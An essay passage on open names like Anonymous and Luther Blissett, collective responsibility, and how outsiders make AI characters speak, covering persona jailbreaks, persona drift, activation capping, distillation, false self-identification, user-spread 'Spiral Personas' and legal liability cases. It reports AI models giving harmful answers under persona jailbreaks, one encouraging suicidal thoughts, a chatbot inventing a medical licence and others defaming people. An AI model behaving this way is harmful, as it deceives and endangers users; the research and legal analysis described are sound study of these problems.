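In principle the dispatcher could have sued. American law lets a claimant file a case against an unknown "John Doe" and ask a judge to make a company identify an account's owner. Courts usually want some evidence of a wrong first. The influential New Jersey ruling in *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001) required claimants to try to notify the anonymous speaker, identify the exact statements and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the speaker's right to anonymity against the strength of the case. The dispatcher, falsely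 accused of a notorious killing, would have had a strong case, but he would have had to pay for it without knowing whether the account's owner lived in the United States or had any money.

He could not have pursued Twitter instead, as Musti pursued the companies hosting Blissett's book, because a federal law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, has protected online services from most claims over what their users post since 1996. A denial and a suspended account were a reasonable response to the false accusation, but neither came from the person who had made it. Other adopters who criticised the post could tell the public it was wrong, but could not retract it or compensate him.

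### Blaming a random collection

If the account's owner is never found, the dispatcher might reasonably wonder whether he can blame Anonymous as a whole. The adopters of an open name are not a group agent, but some philosophers think even an unorganised set of people can be to blame.

The American philosopher Virginia Held made this argument in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970). She imagines seven strangers in an underground train carriage. One begins to strangle another while the other five, who could easily stop him together but not safely alone, sit and watch. Held thinks we can blame the five collectively, even though they never agreed to act as a group, because any reasonable person would have seen what needed doing.

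In another of Held's examples, passers-by find a man trapped under a collapsed building, and he dies while they argue about how to free him. They can't be blamed for failing to carry out one particular plan, since it wasn't obvious which plan was best. But Held says they may be to blame for not organising themselves well enough to choose one.

Most people who have used the name Anonymous were not in the position of Held's passengers. Someone in Warsaw who had worn a paper mask two years earlier, and was asleep when the accusation went out, had no reason to know about it and could not have prevented it. The people in the chat room were much closer to the passengers. They saw that an accusation was coming that could get somebody killed, and it was obvious that they shouldn't publish the name without better evidence. Those who urged caution did at least part of what Held would ask of them.

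Her second example suggests that the people in the chat room could have agreed not to publish a name until two others had checked the evidence independently. This would not have given them control over Anonymous, and an impatient participant could still have ignored the agreement, but they could have refused to pass on an unchecked accusation from their own accounts. On Held's argument, adopters only have to organise themselves for long enough to prevent a foreseeable harm, without turning the open name into an organisation.

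### Kutz on taking part

Held is mainly concerned with people who fail to act. Christopher Kutz, another American philosopher, deals with people who act but whose contributions make no difference. In *Complicity* (2000) he argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, even if the result would have been the same without them. He discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved thousands of airmen. No single crew's bombs made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. If people were responsible only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would be responsible for it, a conclusion Kutz rejects.

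Kutz focuses on *participatory intention*, the intention to do one's part in something people are doing together. The participants need not know one another or agree on every detail, but their intentions have to overlap enough to be about the same act.

Kutz would disagree with Omidyar about the PayPal 14. A volunteer who aimed Low Orbit Ion Cannon at PayPal meant to help jam the site and can't escape blame by pointing out that the botnets would have done it anyway. That doesn't settle how severely to punish the volunteer, because an accomplice can be answerable for taking part without being as answerable as the organiser, and jamming a payment site for a few hours is far less serious than bombing a city. Newcomers who didn't know that anyone was using a botnet also intended to join something closer to a sit-in than what was really happening.

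He would probably not hold most adopters of an open name responsible for most of what others do under it. A caller to *Radio Blissett* in 1995 did not intend to take part in the Ryanair hoax of 2015. The man who broke into the British abortion provider's website used the same name as the Anons who protested against Scientology, but he did not share a plan with them, and many of them would have been appalled by the break-in.

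### Lending the name its reputation

A better argument for holding adopters responsible for what strangers do under the name starts from their shared reputation, which the Luther Blissett Project cited to justify its copyright rule. If adopters share the credit for one another's acts, perhaps they should also share the blame.

People who adopt an open name make later acts under it more effective. Newspapers and Twitter users paid attention to the accusation in Ferguson partly because people acting as Anonymous had exposed real wrongdoing before. The same claim from an unknown account would have worried the accused dispatcher less.

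But contributing to a reputation is a weak ground for blame. Honest doctors make medicine respectable, which makes it easier for quacks to deceive people, and we don't hold the doctors responsible for the quacks. The comparison is imperfect because doctors try to keep quacks out, while the founders of an open name invite everyone in. People who invite strangers to use a name should therefore expect some of them to misuse it. They bear more responsibility if the persona they promote encourages a particular kind of harm, for example if they tell newcomers that Anonymous ruins people's lives for laughs.

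A more reasonable demand is that adopters help put things right when doing so takes little effort. If someone else makes a false accusation as Anonymous, the owner of an Anonymous account with a million followers did not cause it, but can correct it in front of many of the people who saw it. An adopter with forty followers can do much less and so owes less. Someone who passed the accusation on owes more than either, including an apology, because they took part in it.

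Holding every adopter responsible would also be dangerous, because prosecutors could convict people for using the name without showing who had pushed the officer on the bus or who had broken into Stratfor. A mask or an old leaflet would be enough to convict someone, and harmless adopters would be the easiest to catch because they have less reason to hide.

### When people need to hide

People whose opponents can punish them for speaking would be worse off if everyone signed with their legal name, as all of these arguments seem to recommend. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the workers who wrote as Ned Ludd had no vote and could not legally form a union. Some of them threatened murder, which anonymity doesn't excuse. But a knitter who only wanted to complain to an employer about wages also had good reason not to sign the letter.

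American courts have recognised this problem. In 1956 Alabama fined the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, $100,000 for refusing to hand over its membership lists. The Supreme Court sided with the NAACP in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), partly because members whose names had come out before had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the court sided with Margaret McIntyre, who had been fined $100 for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The court called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

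An open name protects such people because nobody keeps a list of who uses it, which is also why the dispatcher had so much trouble finding somebody to answer for the accusation. An open name can't hide a frightened worker from an employer and still reliably reveal a careless accuser to the person accused.

The case for anonymity is strongest when someone with little power criticises someone who can retaliate, and weakest when an adopter exposes a private person while staying hidden. Blissett's book falls between the two. Musti was a public official with the power to jail people, and according to Bui she gave interviews to the local press at least three times a week during the investigation, so she had ways to reply. The people who wrote the book as Blissett had reason to be wary of her, but they had a publisher and could have criticised her conduct without calling her mentally unstable.

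If a publisher agrees to answer for a book, a person the book harms can sometimes get compensation without learning who wrote it, and the author can stay hidden as long as the publisher keeps quiet. The court in Bologna came close to this arrangement when it awarded Musti damages without deciding who had written the book. The arrangement failed in practice because Castelvecchi named Bui and then went bankrupt. The dispatcher in Missouri had no such protection, because the only company involved, Twitter, had never agreed to answer for what its users wrote.

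## How can outsiders speak as an AI character?

An AI character is the persona that a language model presents, such as a named assistant. It usually has an owner. For example, Anthropic trains the assistant Claude, runs the service people use to talk to it and can close users' accounts. Outsiders can still get Claude, or something very like it, to say things that Anthropic never approved. They can push the original model out of its usual character, tell another model to play Claude, or train another model on Claude's answers. For some characters, users also share a text that produces much the same persona on whatever model the reader uses.

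### How a model gets a character

A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, its *parameters*, until it is good at predicting what comes next in books, web pages and forum discussions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that this requires modelling people. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David for a reference, not knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The paper compares a pretrained model to an author who can write many characters.

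The assistant is one of these characters. A developer can get a rough version by laying out the text as a dialogue and letting the model write the assistant's lines. Askell and colleagues did this in 2021 by placing fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Developers now also use post-training, in which they further adjust the model's parameters so that it writes the assistant's lines more as they want. Whoever sets up a conversation can also add instructions, called a system prompt, that might tell the model to answer as a tutor or a pirate.

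On this account, training on an answer makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. This explains why a model that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people, since someone who slips security holes into other people's software is more likely than most to be malicious. The wider change did not appear when the training examples included a request for insecure code, because writing it on request is weak evidence of a person's character. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers, but it gives a reason to expect that people who copy one part of a character will get other parts too.

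### Pushing the original model out of character

Jailbreaks get a model to act against the limits or character its developer trained into it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far a model can move from its usual character. They used Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, three open-weight models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. They had each model play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in every role. For each role, they averaged the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

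In all three models, the largest difference between roles was between sober professionals, such as reviewers and consultants, and figures such as bards and ghosts. The default assistant was close to the professional end. The researchers named the direction from the average role to the default assistant the "Assistant Axis".

They then tried 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a persona likely to answer it. Depending on the model, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without the persona. Another language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched a human's on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

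Models could also slip out of the assistant character when nobody was trying to make them. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to fifteen turns. The three models they tested mostly stayed in character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted when the user discussed emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. Moving away from the assistant did not always lead to harm, however. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

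The researchers also tested a way to keep a model in character, which they call activation capping. At several stages of the computation, it changes the activations *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far along it the model is, and *τ* is a chosen minimum. Suppose *v* has length 1 and the minimum is 5. If the model is at 7, min(7 − 5, 0) is 0 and nothing changes. If it is at 3, min(3 − 5, 0) is −2, so the formula adds 2*v* and brings the model back to 5. In Qwen and Llama, capping cut harmful answers to the jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

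Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its assistant persona. The percentages don't apply to the leading assistants of late 2026, which are much newer than these three models and have other safeguards. Capping also helps only if the person running the model wants it. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can leave it out, or use the same axis to push the model away from the assistant persona.

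A jailbroken Claude behaves wrongly, but its answers still come from Claude's own parameters, on Anthropic's service, under Claude's name. Marks and colleagues think that some jailbreaks impair the model's portrayal of its usual character instead of bringing out another one. Either way, the outsider provokes the misbehaviour rather than taking on Claude's persona.

### Telling another model to play the part

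Anyone can instruct a model to answer as another company's assistant, and the model may need only a description of that assistant to do so. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues recount, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German." When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although they had never trained it on examples of German answers. People have written far more about famous assistants than about Pangolin, and specifications for some of them are public, so other models have probably learned something about how to play them.

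A model can take on a role without giving up its own name. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen the role of a debugger and asked its name, it answered that it was Qwen, a language model. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant persona, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

Models that reason at length before answering seem harder to mislead about their identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports testing four such models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 314 of 320 trials, they corrected the researchers and gave the right model family, such as Claude or Gemini. For experiments that depended on changing how a model identified itself, the researchers used GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason this way and were easier to confuse.

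A seller can also put a famous name on a different model without having it imitate the character. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a way to detect this by asking for one-word answers, such as the name of a colour or a fruit. Most models give the same popular answers, but each also repeats a few unusual ones. With forty answers, the method identified the right model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time, and it still worked when the model had a system prompt. Of 96 services tested, 92 were running the model they advertised, one had substituted another, and two were unresolved. An unusual reasoning setting could explain the result for the remaining service.

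Relabelling happens, but it was rare in this sample. These experiments tested whether models accept a role or a name, not how faithfully they copy a particular assistant. They therefore give stronger evidence that a model will accept the name "Claude" than that it will respond as Claude would.

### Training another model on the character's answers

Developers often train a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*. This is a normal way to make a cheap version of one's own product, but it is more controversial when the answers come from a competitor's model.

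In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* noted that none of the three had responded publicly by publication. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers further cases up to August 2026. According to WDEZ, these involved seven Chinese labs, and Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba.

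The NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and stated that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its model Kimi K3. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the agencies treat them as a threat to American leadership in AI, so independent evidence is useful.

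In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) collected short stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. They asked leading models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. The three best detectors, two from Anthropic and one from Google, named the right lab for about 98% or more of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. But they named Claude as the author of at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3 and by GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

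A detector might answer "Claude" because it doesn't recognise a new model and falls back on a famous one. Desai and colleagues think this explains most of the mistakes about other open-weight models, because the detectors cited few of Claude's distinctive habits in those texts. In texts by Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however, all three detectors found the same dry wit as in Claude's writing, and one noted Claude's habit of putting spaces around dashes. They found these habits much less often in earlier Kimi and GLM models. A separate statistical comparison of style showed the same change.

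The labels alone are weak evidence, because two of the detectors also attributed most texts by the older Kimi K2 to Claude, although the American agencies connect that model with data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The change in habits between versions is more convincing, and it fits the agencies' account of Kimi K3.

Anthropic said that the three companies it accused in February wanted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using software tools. If Moonshot wanted the same skills for Kimi K3, it also got some of Claude's wit, as Marks and colleagues' account would predict. It is less clear whether the model acquired Claude's values. Anthropic argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, but we can't infer what a model would refuse to do from a story it wrote with Claude's humour and punctuation.

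### Models that give the wrong name

Some models identify themselves as another company's product. This is weaker evidence of copying than a similar style, though people often take it as proof. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misstated their identity. Google's Gemini-Pro, for example, had claimed in Chinese to be a model from Baidu. The researchers compared the outputs of the confused models with those of the models they claimed to be, found clear differences, and attributed the confusion to hallucination. The differences are good evidence that the confused models weren't relabelled copies, but a model could have learned from some of another's answers and still produce different text overall.

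Later studies found the same problem. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models claimed the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), Krishna and Jain asked 16 models indirect questions about their identity, in up to 120 conversations per model. They asked one model, for instance, how a museum label about it would read in fifty years. The share of conversations with a direct false claim ranged from zero to 82%, with MiniMax-M2.5 the highest. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The researchers call their results correlative. They used another model to judge the answers, and humans did not check all of its judgments. That model sometimes confused direct claims with hedged ones.

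Kimi K2.5 gave a false identity in 61% of conversations, while its successor, K2.6, did so in 11%. Krishna and Jain suspect that the developers trained K2.6 more carefully on its own identity.

A model can also give the wrong name while writing in a recognisable style of its own. Kimi K2.5 often did this in Desai and colleagues' study, where the best detector correctly attributed 93% of its texts to Moonshot. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) sensibly uses separate measures for false claims of identity and for similar answers. A developer who wants to hide where a model's training data came from can probably correct the name more easily than the style.

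### Personas that users pass on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 post by Adele Lopez on the forum LessWrong, describes AI characters that no company had designed. Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts belonging to people who believed they had "awakened" an AI. Their chatbots wrote at length about consciousness, recursion and especially spirals, so Lopez called the characters Spiral Personas. Lopez found almost no cases from before January 2025. Cases multiplied that April, mostly among people using GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

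Users spread these characters with two kinds of text. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a persona of this general type. A "spore" is a larger store of information about one persona, meant to let it continue in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half of them worked. Some people also posted manifestos, hoping that developers would train future models on them.

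This is one person's reading of public posts. Lopez found few full transcripts, didn't count cases systematically and judged by eye whether a seed had produced "the right sort of vibe", so "about half" isn't a reliable success rate for seeds in general. The timing also suggests that a change to ChatGPT mattered at least as much as the texts, and Lopez blames an update in late March.

Lopez compares the characters to parasites because many of them reinforce their users' false beliefs and prompt those users to spread the characters. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that people had used this comparison mainly to describe the phenomenon, and asks what predictions follow from it. The comparison may understate how deliberately some users act. Someone who thinks a persona is conscious and about to disappear might copy it to another model out of kindness. They would be mistaken about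 the persona, but they would still be choosing to spread it, as people chose to pass on the name Luther Blissett.

A seed works rather like an open name, because anyone can copy it and the person who wrote it can't withdraw it. But a seed spreads a manner among personas that users name differently, while Luther Blissett was one name shared by people with many ways of writing. A spore keeps one persona's name and history, so sharing it is closer to giving someone the notes for a role.

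### What passes from one speaker to another

Speaking as an AI character can mean sharing its name, its style, its parameters or its *dispositions* (what it tends to do and refuse). People who adopt an open name share the name and often the style, but never the parameters, because each person has their own brain.

| What the outsider does | Name | Style | Parameters | Dispositions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
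| Pushes the original model out of character | The official name still appears on the service | May change | The same | Different, at least for that conversation |
| Tells another model to play the part | Shared, if the model accepts it | Imitated from a description or from memory | Different | Probably still mostly the other model's |
| Trains another model on the answers | Sometimes appears by accident | Can carry over strongly | Different | Uncertain |
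| Passes on a persona text | Shared by spores, rarely by seeds | Shared, when the text works | Those of whatever model the reader uses | Uncertain |

An AI character's official parameters can also run under another name. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, into believing that it was a MiniMax product. If this worked, a programmer at MiniMax would have been using Claude's parameters and skills under a different name. The dishonest seller in *Forty Questions* did the opposite and gave customers the name without the official parameters.

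### Open by right and open in practice

Nobody is entitled to stop someone from adopting the name Luther Blissett, but Anthropic can restrict how people use Claude. Its terms forbid some uses, and it can suspend accounts, change the system prompt or retrain the model. A retrained model replaces the old one for everybody on the official service, so Anthropic has more control over how Claude behaves there than Luther Blissett's founders had over their persona.

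A name is open in practice when nobody can effectively stop others from adopting it, even though someone may have the right to. Claude is partly open in this sense. Anthropic found that when it banned a fraudulent account, a new one took its place, and that one reseller had run more than 20,000 such accounts at once. If an outsider has already collected Claude's answers to train a competing model, closing the account doesn't remove them from the training data. Similarly, the people who ran Anonymous's chat servers could ban someone from a channel but couldn't stop that person from using the name.

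Monty Cantsin was the reverse case, because anyone had the right to use the name but most outsiders thought it belonged to Istvan Kantor. The public knows who owns Claude and may assume that the owner is responsible for more than it controls.

How open a character is in practice depends on which part an outsider wants. The style is easy to copy, and one line of instructions can give a model the name. A closed model's parameters are much harder to get, because the developer keeps them on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model has released the parameters and can't recall them, though it may still object if someone sells an altered version under the original name. Spiral Personas are the most open, since no company claims them, but each one needs a model to run on, and that model's developer can make the persona harder to bring out.

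### Who is the adopter?

Li and colleagues' title jokingly applies the film line "I'm Spartacus" to models that misidentify themselves. The person who shouted it in the film knew that he was not Spartacus and adopted the name to protect someone. A model that claims to be ChatGPT because its training data was full of ChatGPT's answers may be mistaken rather than deliberately adopting the name.

In most cases, someone writes the jailbreak, the instructions or the spore because they want a character to say something. That person resembles someone who adopts an open name, except that they don't write the character's words and may not foresee them. The conversations that drifted in Lu and colleagues' experiment are harder to describe this way, because a distressed user who talks Llama out of character doesn't mean to speak as anybody.

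It is an open question whether the character also has intentions. Marks and colleagues describe two extreme views. In one, the underlying model has its own goals and uses the assistant only as a mask. In the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character but has no goals of its own, so any goals belong to the character. Lopez holds a view close to the second, treating the persona as the agent and the model as the material it runs on. If that is right, moving a persona to another model might also move its goals. But Lopez also found personas that opposed the spiral movement and seemed merely to reflect their users' opinions, which suggests that at least some of the apparent goals came from users.

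With distillation, perhaps nobody adopted the character. If the accusations are right, Moonshot wanted Claude's abilities and had no reason to want its sense of humor. A reader who mistakes a Kimi K3 story for Claude's work is a little like the postmaster at Leeds in 1812, who blamed the croppers for a fire although no one had sent a threatening letter.

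## Who answers for what an AI character says when outsiders control it?

Responsibility depends mostly on who controlled the model that produced the words, and readers who see only the character's name usually can't tell who that was. The developer is most responsible when its own service makes a false claim unprompted, and least responsible when a stranger alters a downloaded copy. Victims tend to pursue a company they can identify, as Lucia Musti did when she sued a publisher because she couldn't sue Luther Blissett.

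### One screenshot, five possible sources

Suppose a company runs a popular assistant called Juniper and has released an open-weight version of it. A screenshot spreads in which Juniper falsely says that a dentist named Ana Ruiz drugged her patients. Ruiz wants to know who is to blame. The words could have come from Juniper itself, from an outsider's imitation of it, or from someone who faked the screenshot with an image editor.

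| Source of the words | Who could know? | What would show it? | Who might have to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official service, used normally | The user and the developer | The developer's log of the conversation | The developer |
| The official service after a jailbreak | The user and the developer | The same log, including the user's instructions | The user, and the developer if the jailbreak was easy to foresee |
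| An altered copy of the open-weight model | Whoever ran the copy | The altered parameters and any records on that person's computer | Whoever altered or ran it |
| Another model playing Juniper | The user and the company running that model | That company's log, including the instruction to play Juniper | The user, and perhaps that company |
| A forged screenshot | The forger | Files on the forger's computer | The forger |

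In all five cases, people who passed the screenshot on may also have to answer for it, especially if they doubted it.

Juniper's developer could search its logs for the sentence about Ruiz. If it found the sentence, the earlier messages would show whether the user had asked an innocent question or had spent an hour coaxing Juniper into an accusation. If it found nothing and its logs were complete, it could truthfully say that the words hadn't come from its service. AnonOps first made this narrowest kind of disavowal about the PlayStation breach. It wouldn't help Ruiz much, because three possible sources would remain, and the developer has no records of any of them. She would also have to trust a search by a company with an interest in finding nothing.

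Ruiz could ask Juniper the question directly, as the conservative activist Robby Starbuck did with Meta's chatbot. In August 2024 Starbuck was campaigning against the diversity policies of the motorcycle maker Harley-Davidson, and an unhappy dealership posted a screenshot of the chatbot's claims about him. Fortune quotes Starbuck as saying that he couldn't believe it was real and that "It was even worse when I checked." Among other things, the chatbot falsely claimed that he had taken part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021.

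His check was good evidence that Meta's chatbot made false claims about him, although it couldn't prove that the dealership's screenshot was genuine. If the chatbot had answered correctly, he would have learned less, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days, and Meta might have fixed the error after someone took the screenshot.

### When the company blames the user

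Starbuck sued Meta and later dropped the case. In October 2025 he sued Google for $15 million over statements generated by its AI tools that he had committed sexual assault and had links to a white supremacist. According to Particle.news' *Google Moves to Dismiss Robby Starbuck Defamation Suit Over AI Outputs*, Google argued that he had misused developer tools to induce *hallucinations*, false statements in a model's output that are worded as fact. Google also complained that he had not disclosed his prompts or named anyone who believed the statements.

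In other words, Google was saying that this was closer to a jailbreak than to normal use. In an earlier public reply, quoted by PPC Land, a spokesperson had instead said that the claims mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard, an older chatbot, and that Google had "addressed" these in 2023. A company can hold both positions, but in the public reply Google admitted that Bard itself had a problem.

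Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) on 24 July 2026. Her ruling lets the suit continue but does not decide whether Google is liable. Starbuck's prompts will probably matter a lot, since they would show whether he asked about himself or asked for an accusation.

Starbuck also alleges that Google deliberately biased its AI against him, and says the chatbot told him so. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) describes this as a theory for proving *actual malice*. A public figure suing for libel in the United States has to prove this, which means showing that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Adams called the theory "sensational" but thought it too early to rule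 out that the AI could understand its own programming. The chatbot's statement is weak evidence unless Google's own records support it. Models often can't correctly name the company that made them, so their accounts of that company's motives are even less reliable.

### A psychiatrist called Emilie

On Character.AI, a service for talking to invented personalities, users make the characters, so a third person is involved. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) says users have created more than eighteen million characters. One was Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

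A state investigator told Emilie, an AI character, that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether she was licensed to practise in Pennsylvania, she said yes and gave an invalid licence number. By 17 April 2026, Emilie had had about 45,500 interactions with users.

The state sued the company on 1 May. Dechert, a law firm, notes that a user had created Emilie, but the state did not sue that user. The state wants a court order to stop chatbots on the service from posing as licensed professionals, and suing one creator could hardly achieve that. The user who wrote "Doctor of psychiatry" also may not have intended the character to make up a licence number, which the company's model supplied.

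In a statement quoted by Legal Reader, Character.AI replied that every chat carries prominent disclaimers that users should treat everything a character says as fiction. This defence is reasonable if the user is playing a game, but much weaker if the user stops playing to ask whether the doctor is real and the character says she is. The character then contradicts the disclaimer, and a depressed person may believe the character.

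The company can, however, delete a character for everyone. A complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) cites a report that Character.AI removed Disney's characters after the studio sent a legal demand. Private people may not know that a character exists. Fortune (2025) reports that Megan Garcia was suing Character.AI over the suicide of her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, when she discovered that the service was hosting chatbots based on him.

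### Grok and the unauthorised change

An owner can also disown what its official character says. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on the social network X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one such reply to a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

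Two days later xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning Pacific time. It said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's "internal policies and core values". xAI could not blame an impostor, because the words came from the real Grok on its real account.

When adopters of Anonymous said that an act betrayed the name, nobody could settle the matter. "Unauthorised" has a clearer meaning at xAI, because the company has a procedure for changing the prompt and should have a record of who changed it. But outsiders couldn't see that record. xAI's statement gave a time and a general description of the change, and IT-Online reports that it also said the company had investigated thoroughly. xAI did not name the person responsible. Grok's answers to users about its past instructions were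 no better evidence than Bard's account of Google.

xAI promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, require a review before employees could change them and have staff watch Grok's answers around the clock. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that whoever made the change had got around the existing review process. The company had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Both explanations may be true, but the second makes the company look more careless, since it had three months' warning that someone could do this.

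The published prompts are the most useful of these measures, because the public can check them for odd instructions. Readers still have to trust that Grok is using the published prompt, and a prompt is only one influence on a model. When Grok later questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust, xAI did not make clear whether the May change was responsible, according to The Decoder (2025).

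Even if xAI's account of who caused the answers is completely accurate, it does not excuse the company, because only xAI could decide who had access to the prompt. A newspaper likewise has to print a correction when its night editor inserts a libel.

### Europe's rules on altered systems

The European Union's AI Act puts most duties on the *provider*, the person or organisation that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the provider's duties for a *high-risk* system, such as one that screens job applicants, pass to anyone who puts their own name or trademark on the system, substantially modifies it, or makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose.

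The European Union amended the article in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July. Under the amendment, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system but must help the new provider by handing over technical documentation, describing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The amendment also lets authorities fine companies that don't cooperate.

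These rules do not apply yet, because the same regulation delayed them until 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In June, the EU was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

If an altered Juniper unfairly rejected someone for a job, Article 25 would help that person. It probably wouldn't help Ruiz, because a chatbot that produces gossip about dentists is not normally a high-risk system.

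A separate test applies to people who alter a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that they may become the provider of a new model if the change uses a third of the computing power that went into the original. Someone can change a model's character with far less. Training on insecure code made one model express a desire to harm people, and that training would have been far below the threshold. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how differently a character will behave.

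The EU has dealt with jailbreaks directly in one narrow area. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if it intends its system to make such material, or if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Businesses and others using AI professionally break it if they use a system for this purpose, including by getting around its safeguards.

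This is a sensible way to divide the blame for a jailbreak. If a company leaves an obvious hole in its safeguards and someone uses it, both are responsible. The regulation also makes some allowance for open-source releases in setting out what a provider should do after someone reports misuse. However, the rule covers only images, video and audio, so it wouldn't apply to a written accusation against Ruiz.

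### California's ban on one excuse

California has a broader law, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025). Defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill as introduced in January 2025 covered only those who had developed or used the AI, and legislators later added those who modified it. The governor approved it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

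The law does not make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or were less at fault than somebody else. If Ruiz sued in California over an altered copy, neither Juniper's developer nor the stranger who altered it could argue that the model had acted by itself. The developer could still blame the stranger for retraining it, and the stranger could blame the developer, so Ruiz would need evidence of what each had done.

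### What a signature or a mark can prove

Juniper's developer could provide some of that evidence by digitally signing every answer. The signatures would distinguish the official service's answers from those of altered copies, imitators and forgers, as long as nobody had stolen the developer's private key.

A signature wouldn't separate normal use from a jailbreak, because the service would sign both answers. Someone could ask Juniper to repeat a sentence about Ruiz and, if it complied, get a valid signature on the accusation. To prevent this, the signature would have to cover the whole conversation, and people would have to share all of it. A log also covers the whole conversation, but usually only the developer can read it. A signature also wouldn't prove whether the accusation is true.

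European law now requires a weaker kind of evidence. AI providers must put machine-readable marks on the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for systems already on the market by August. A mark need only show that an AI generated the content, so Ruiz might not learn from it which model was used, let alone who was using it.

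A missing mark is even less informative. The Commission exempts source code, very short strings of characters and standard editing, and nobody has to label content made before August. Marks can also disappear, since a screenshot loses any information attached to the original file. A developer can instead hide a pattern in the model's choice of words, but one sentence is usually too short to reveal it, and rewording can destroy it. Someone running an open-weight copy may be able to switch the marking off.

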